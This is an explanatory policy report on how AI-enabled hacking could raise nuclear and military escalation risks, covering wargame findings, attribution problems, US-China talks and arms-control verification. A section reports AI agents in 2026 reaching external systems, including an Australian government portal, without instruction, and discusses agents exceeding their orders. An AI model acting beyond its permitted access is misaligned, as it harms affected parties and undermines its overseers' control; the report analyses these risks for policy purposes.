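The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports another experiment, in which 52 per cent of 800 people recruited online chose to de-escalate and only 18 per cent chose to escalate with an offensive response. But Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans supported retaliating in kind against cyberattacks and became willing to go further as the economic damage and deaths increased. Even in the survey by Kreps and Schneider, two in five people would have bombed a country that killed thousands by hacking.

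### Why leaders have held back

The effects of a cyberattack are usually temporary and hard to predict. When hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, the power came back within hours. A missile attack on the same substations could have caused a much longer blackout. An attacker that wants to escalate therefore has better weapons, and a victim can often repair the damage before deciding how to respond.

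Secrecy also helps prevent escalation. Lonergan and Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that when an attacker can plausibly deny an operation, both governments have time to calm down. A leader whose voters don't know about an attack is under less pressure to retaliate. Leaders may also avoid destructive attacks because these would reveal access to a network that they could otherwise keep using to spy.

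Finally, governments have mostly treated hacking as less serious than armed force, so a leader can respond to a provocation with a cyberattack instead of sending troops or aircraft. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, cites a claim that cyber operations have given great powers "escalatory offramps" in this way. But treating hacking as less serious is only a habit, and governments might abandon it after a cyberattack that killed many people.

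### Which of these reasons could AI remove?

AI is most likely to weaken the first reason. If AI agents can carry out long attacks on real networks as reliably as they have in some tests, a government could use them to disable many power companies at once and attack the companies again as they recovered. Leal and Musgrave's results suggest that more damage would bring more public pressure to retaliate with force.

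AI has mixed effects on the secrecy of cyberattacks. An AI agent that tries thousands of passwords is easier to notice, and security companies often publish what they find. But criminals and several states now use the same tools, so it may be harder to prove which government was responsible. AI could also make stolen access less valuable, because a government that can soon break in again loses less by using its access for sabotage.

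Competition over AI might lower the threshold between hacking and armed force, although nothing about AI directly removes it. If leaders come to believe that a stolen model could decide the balance of power, they might treat the theft as an attack, whereas in the past they would have seen it as ordinary spying.

More incidents could raise the risk of war even if each remained unlikely to start one. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a war, the chance of war in any year would be 2 per cent at about 20 incidents a year, the average in the dataset, and 18 per cent at 200. The past record can't rule out that level of risk, because there would still be a 65 per cent chance of getting through 433 incidents without a war. But most of the known AI-assisted campaigns have stolen information or access, which probably carries less risk than sabotage.

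### When spying on nuclear command looks like an attack

Governments have strong reasons to hack a rival's nuclear command systems (NC3). Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) explains that access provides intelligence in peacetime and could help with a counterforce attack in war, although getting in remotely is difficult.

James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how hacking could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe because one side did not foresee how the other would interpret its actions. For example, American hackers might enter a Chinese network that records the positions of mobile missile launchers, solely to find out whether China is preparing to fire. If Chinese defenders discover the malicious software, they may not have time during the crisis to work out what it does.

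Even if Chinese investigators establish that the American hackers' software can only copy data, the hackers could still use the flaw that let them in to install something destructive. The stolen launcher positions would also help the United States destroy the launchers. Chinese leaders would therefore have reason to move the launchers or raise the alert level, even though nobody in Washington had planned an attack.

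A state could also suspect a cyberattack without finding any intruder, because a sophisticated attack might leave no visible trace. If a radio link failed because of an old component, its operators might blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise have to take responsibility. Acton contrasts this with a false missile warning, which people can recognise as false when no missiles arrive.

He doubts that hackers could permanently shut down a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear powers have several ways to send orders, so a cyberattack would more likely act as a "pause button" for some of them. A pause could still help an attacker by delaying retaliation while its missiles destroyed the other side's launchers. Russian experts disagree about the danger. Three of them, including a former general in the nuclear forces, wrote that Russia's command systems were isolated and probably safe, while another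 influential scholar thought cyber weapons might paralyse the whole system.

### Systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces

A cyberattack may affect a nuclear system even if the attacker doesn't intend it to. American early-warning satellites, for example, support missile defence as well as nuclear warning. Russia might hack them during a conventional war to help its missiles get through. Acton warns that American leaders could conclude that Russia was trying to blind them before a nuclear attack. At the time he wrote, American policy explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

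Malicious software can also spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one. A planner can estimate how far a bomb might miss its target, but estimating where software will spread requires detailed knowledge of how the enemy's networks connect. Testing the software on those networks could reveal it to the enemy.

Separating the two kinds of system would reduce these mistakes, but Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that it would also let an attacker be surer of what it is hitting. If the nuclear networks also depend on a few central hubs, this certainty could encourage a deliberate first strike. She thinks separate networks with many small hubs and routes would be the safest, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

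AI adds to this problem because machine learning works best when armed forces pool their data. Modern warning systems have many sensors, so hacking one satellite does little harm, but the centres that combine the sensors' reports are fewer and more valuable. Schneider is most worried about hackers secretly changing the data at such a centre, because officers who discovered the change might distrust everything else they saw.

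### The wargame on hacking nuclear command

*The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) notes that there is little real-world evidence on how leaders would react in such situations. To study their reactions, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

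The experimenters randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a way to hack the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. They told other teams that the neighbour could do the same to them (a "vulnerability"). The remaining teams had both or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
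|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The teams with only a vulnerability did not use their weapons early, although many theories predict that a country will do so if it fears losing control of them. Many players on these teams said that the vulnerability made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work.

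The exploit was more dangerous because it made teams confident. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both. Of the 43 teams that described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 planned to hack its NC3. More than 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway.

If the four groups were about equal in size, only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. But if the exploit made no difference, it is very unlikely that all nine teams would have had it.

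Because of this vulnerability, some teams planned to let lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons if hackers cut off the leadership. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Under such a plan, a commander who mistook spying for an attack could start a nuclear war.

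The game probably overstates how useful hacking would be. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be, to see whether even such an exploit would affect decisions. The teams had no live opponent, and only 16 per cent of the players had nuclear expertise. Still, the result suggests how competition over AI could do harm. Officials who hear that a model broke into a well-defended test network every time may expect it to work equally well on a real nuclear network, where nobody can safely test it.

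### When nobody ordered the intrusion

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders. War on the Rocks points out that governments struggle to do this quickly and confidently enough to decide on retaliation. AI agents make it harder to establish who gave the orders. Investigators might trace an intrusion to an American company's computers within hours, but an agent may have gone beyond its instructions, so possibly no one ordered the intrusion.

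In 2026, AI developers' agents reached external systems, including an Australian government portal, without anyone having told them to. This happened outside a crisis, and Australia, as an American ally, had no reason to expect an American attack. China or Russia might react very differently to a similar incident.

Suppose a similar agent enters a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan, and Chinese investigators trace it to an American AI laboratory. They would have to consider at least four explanations:

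- The agent acted outside its instructions.
- A criminal or another state had taken control of it.
- The American government was using it to spy.
- The American government was preparing an attack.

The last explanation would be hard to dismiss because hacking can help prepare for a physical attack. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) gives the example of disabling radar so that forces can approach undetected. Chinese officials may also see little difference between a private laboratory and the American state.

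The timing would affect how officials read the same evidence. Suppose that in quiet times stray agents cause nine such intrusions for every one that Washington orders, so the chance that Washington ordered any particular intrusion is 10 per cent. If Washington orders 20 times as many in a crisis and stray agents cause the same number as before, that chance rises to 69 per cent.

An American denial would not help much, because Washington would also deny an intrusion it had ordered. The laboratory's records might be more convincing, but they could reveal commercial or military secrets, and Beijing might suspect that they were forged. Signs that the same agent had also broken into universities and hotels that day would be better evidence, because they would make a malfunction seem much more likely. Earlier accidents would make an innocent explanation more believable but also give governments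 a ready-made excuse.

China could respond cautiously by disconnecting the affected network. If it instead hacked the laboratory to stop the agent, American officials might think China was trying to sabotage their AI programme. Stray agents could cause accidents even between friendly countries, but rivalry makes this kind of misreading more likely. Rivalry may also cause more accidents if it leads developers to cut testing short.

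### Scenarios from the US-China dialogue

Experts from both countries have been discussing similar dangers in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Two participants published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

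Melanie Sisson of Brookings described an autonomous system that malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control. The country it attacked might be unable to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack. She wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. This rule would prohibit governments from giving an agent that authority, but it wouldn't by itself stop an agent that was already disobeying its instructions.

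Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai described a faster sequence in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes that response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. If each side's software took 30 seconds to react, the two could exchange 20 actions in ten minutes. Jiang proposed a military hotline for such incidents.

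The warning about minutes applies best to automated exchanges like this one, or to a hack that coincides with a false missile warning. An intrusion alone doesn't force leaders to decide before a missile lands, so they can usually wait while technicians investigate. They would be less willing to wait if they feared the hackers were about to cut their link to their nuclear forces.

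## Can rival states limit these dangers by agreement?

Agreements could make some accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but no existing agreement limits the AI that the United States or China may build. The two governments have said humans should control nuclear weapons and major military operations, and have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. None of these promises comes with inspections. Older agreements between rivals suggest that simple rules can work without inspections if both sides want to avoid the same accident.

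### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's summary of the meeting included the same point. This political commitment is not legally binding and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could let AI judge whether a missile warning was real, or draft the options for its leader, without breaking it.

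A year later, the UN General Assembly went further in Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system (NC3). It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself, but it does not bind states.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

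These votes don't show that the nuclear powers want to automate launches. The resolution quotes the American and Chinese statement, as well as a British and French policy of keeping humans in control of actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The British and French policy is wider than the American and Chinese statement because it also covers the information a leader receives. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

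Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen that month does not mention AI. Its four points concern nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). The promised nuclear dialogue has no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

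### American and Chinese accounts of the AI talks

After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China, as quoted by War on the Rocks, said more loosely that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. A few days later a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

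The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it did. American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI during trade talks in September, before the summit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but there is no clear public evidence that officials met separately.

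In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent gave two versions of what the presidents had agreed. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version would allow a general to approve a week of air strikes and let AI pick every target without further approval, but the first might not.

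The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This wording is broader than Bessent's account but does not specifically mention military operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out.

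### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles, but a copy of a leading AI model might fit on a pocket-sized drive. The model's behaviour can also change after an inspection. An inspector might confirm that a drone needs human approval before it fires, and a software update could remove that requirement the next day.

Nuclear inspectors have solved some difficult problems with physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test. Methods for working out what happens inside neural networks can't yet give proof that experts everywhere would accept.

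Inspections can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited by Perry World House, argue that this is why arms control is so rare. An inspection has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. For example, China might have to let American inspectors study the code of its targeting software to prove that it always waits for human approval. The inspectors could also learn which decoys fool the software. Inspectors who count the warheads on a missile learn much less about how to defeat it.

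Some sceptics add that AI changes too fast for treaties. Perry World House considers this overstated, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology and an agreement only has to keep up with what they actually use. It also sees an advantage in the role of private companies, because some of their testing standards are already public and governments could refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes.

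### What inspectors could check

Advanced chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so they are easier to track than software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres. Each new AI chip would also carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove how the chip had been used. Representatives of rival countries would watch the factories and test a random sample of the finished devices.

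If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and recognise every altered one, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a state that has altered 1,000 devices. The chance falls to about 10 per cent for 100 altered devices and rises to over 99.99 per cent for 10,000. Sampling therefore works best against a large secret training project, which would need many thousands of chips. It would do little to stop a thief, who, according to Aarne and Petrie, might need to tamper with only one device to extract a powerful model.

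This system does not exist, and the rivals would first have to agree on a design that neither suspected of having a hidden way in. They would also have to account for the powerful chips that companies already own. Even then, counting chips would show how much computing a country could do, but not whether it was using them to design medicines or weapons.

Governments can check some procedures too. They could exchange written rules for nuclear command, or let observers watch an exercise in which two officers must approve a simulated launch. This would show that the procedure exists, though not that crews would follow it in war.

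### How three older agreements performed

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1967, after Israel attacked an American spy ship by mistake, Washington used the hotline to explain that the aircraft it was sending towards the fighting were going to help the ship. The hotline did not prevent every dangerous step, and in 1973 the United States still raised the alert level of its nuclear forces.

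A similar link later carried warnings about hacking. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks.

A hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for open communication channels and ways to manage crises. It won't be clear whether China will use them until a crisis occurs.

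The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with American and Soviet ships and aircraft that harassed each other and sometimes collided. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required ships to signal what they were about to do and set up yearly meetings between the navies. Serious incidents reportedly fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by 1974, although better relations may explain part of the fall. The agreement did not limit either fleet or settle every dispute. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

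American and Chinese rules for encounters at sea and in the air, agreed in 2014, have worked less well. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. China blames American surveillance flights near its coast. Rules like these work poorly when one side deliberately creates danger to drive the other away.

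India and Pakistan agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including power stations, research reactors and enrichment plants. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, even after the Kargil war of 1999. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Still, neither is known to have attacked the other's nuclear plants, even during the fighting of May 2025.

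It is hard to know how much the agreement restrains either side, because both already have a reason not to bomb a reactor: doing so could spread radioactive material across the border. In May 2025 India struck military bases that probably had nuclear roles. The agreement may therefore mostly protect sites that neither side was eager to attack.

### Which measure fits which danger?

| Danger | Possible agreement | Main weakness |
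|---|---|---|
| A launch on a false warning | Humans make the decision and know where AI shaped the evidence | Approval may become a formality |
| Hacking that looks like an attack on nuclear command | No AI-run operations against NC3, and quick notice of accidents | Spies may ignore the ban |
| Attacks on data centres | Yearly lists of protected civilian sites | A site may start doing military work |
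| A disarming strike or preventive attack | Limits on the capability itself | No accepted way to verify limits on AI |

Human control helps most if it applies before the final decision, because a leader may trust a mistaken AI report. A stronger promise would require officers to check the original sensor data without AI before they advise a leader. This check takes time, so the promise would work better for a government that does not plan to launch on warning.

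A ban on hacking nuclear command could leave far fewer intrusions to misread but give the victim more reason to fear each one. Suppose 99 of every 100 intrusions are only spying and one is preparation for an attack. If the ban stopped 90 of the spying operations but not the attack preparation, the share of intrusions that were preparation for an attack would rise from one in 100 to one in ten.

The incident channel could help with intrusions that nobody ordered. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. But each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said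 that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

Speed also matters for trust. If Washington reports a stray AI agent before Beijing has found it, Beijing can more easily believe it was an accident, because a government that was spying would have little reason to reveal its own operation. The same explanation would sound like an excuse if it came a week after Chinese investigators had traced the agent to an American laboratory.

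Rival states could list data centres that they agree not to attack, as India and Pakistan do with nuclear sites. The list would reveal little, since satellites can already find the largest data centres. But bombing a data centre doesn't spread radiation, so an attacker has less reason to hold back. Each country would also have to keep military work out of the listed buildings, and its rival could hardly check this without seeing customers' data. A list would therefore suit data centres that serve hospitals and banks better than those that train models for the armed forces.

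### Do promises without inspections help?

Sceptics can point out that governments have given up very little in the promises made so far. Biden and Xi ruled out something that neither country was known to be planning. Governments can also abandon voluntary measures easily. In 2023 Russia said it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks adds that negotiations can become an end in themselves.

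An earlier promise about hacking had mixed results. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

The usual reply is that these promises are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the chance of misreading a rival. They can be useful without limiting weapons. The 1972 agreement made encounters at sea safer while both navies kept their ships, and the 1967 message about American aircraft didn't need an inspector to verify it. War on the Rocks notes that promises can also give early warning, because a rival that suddenly stops following the usual rules may be preparing something.

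This reply is convincing for accidents and false alarms, which both sides want to avoid, but much weaker when the fear is justified. If American AI could find most of China's missile launchers, a hotline would not make the launchers safer, and China would still have reason to build more.
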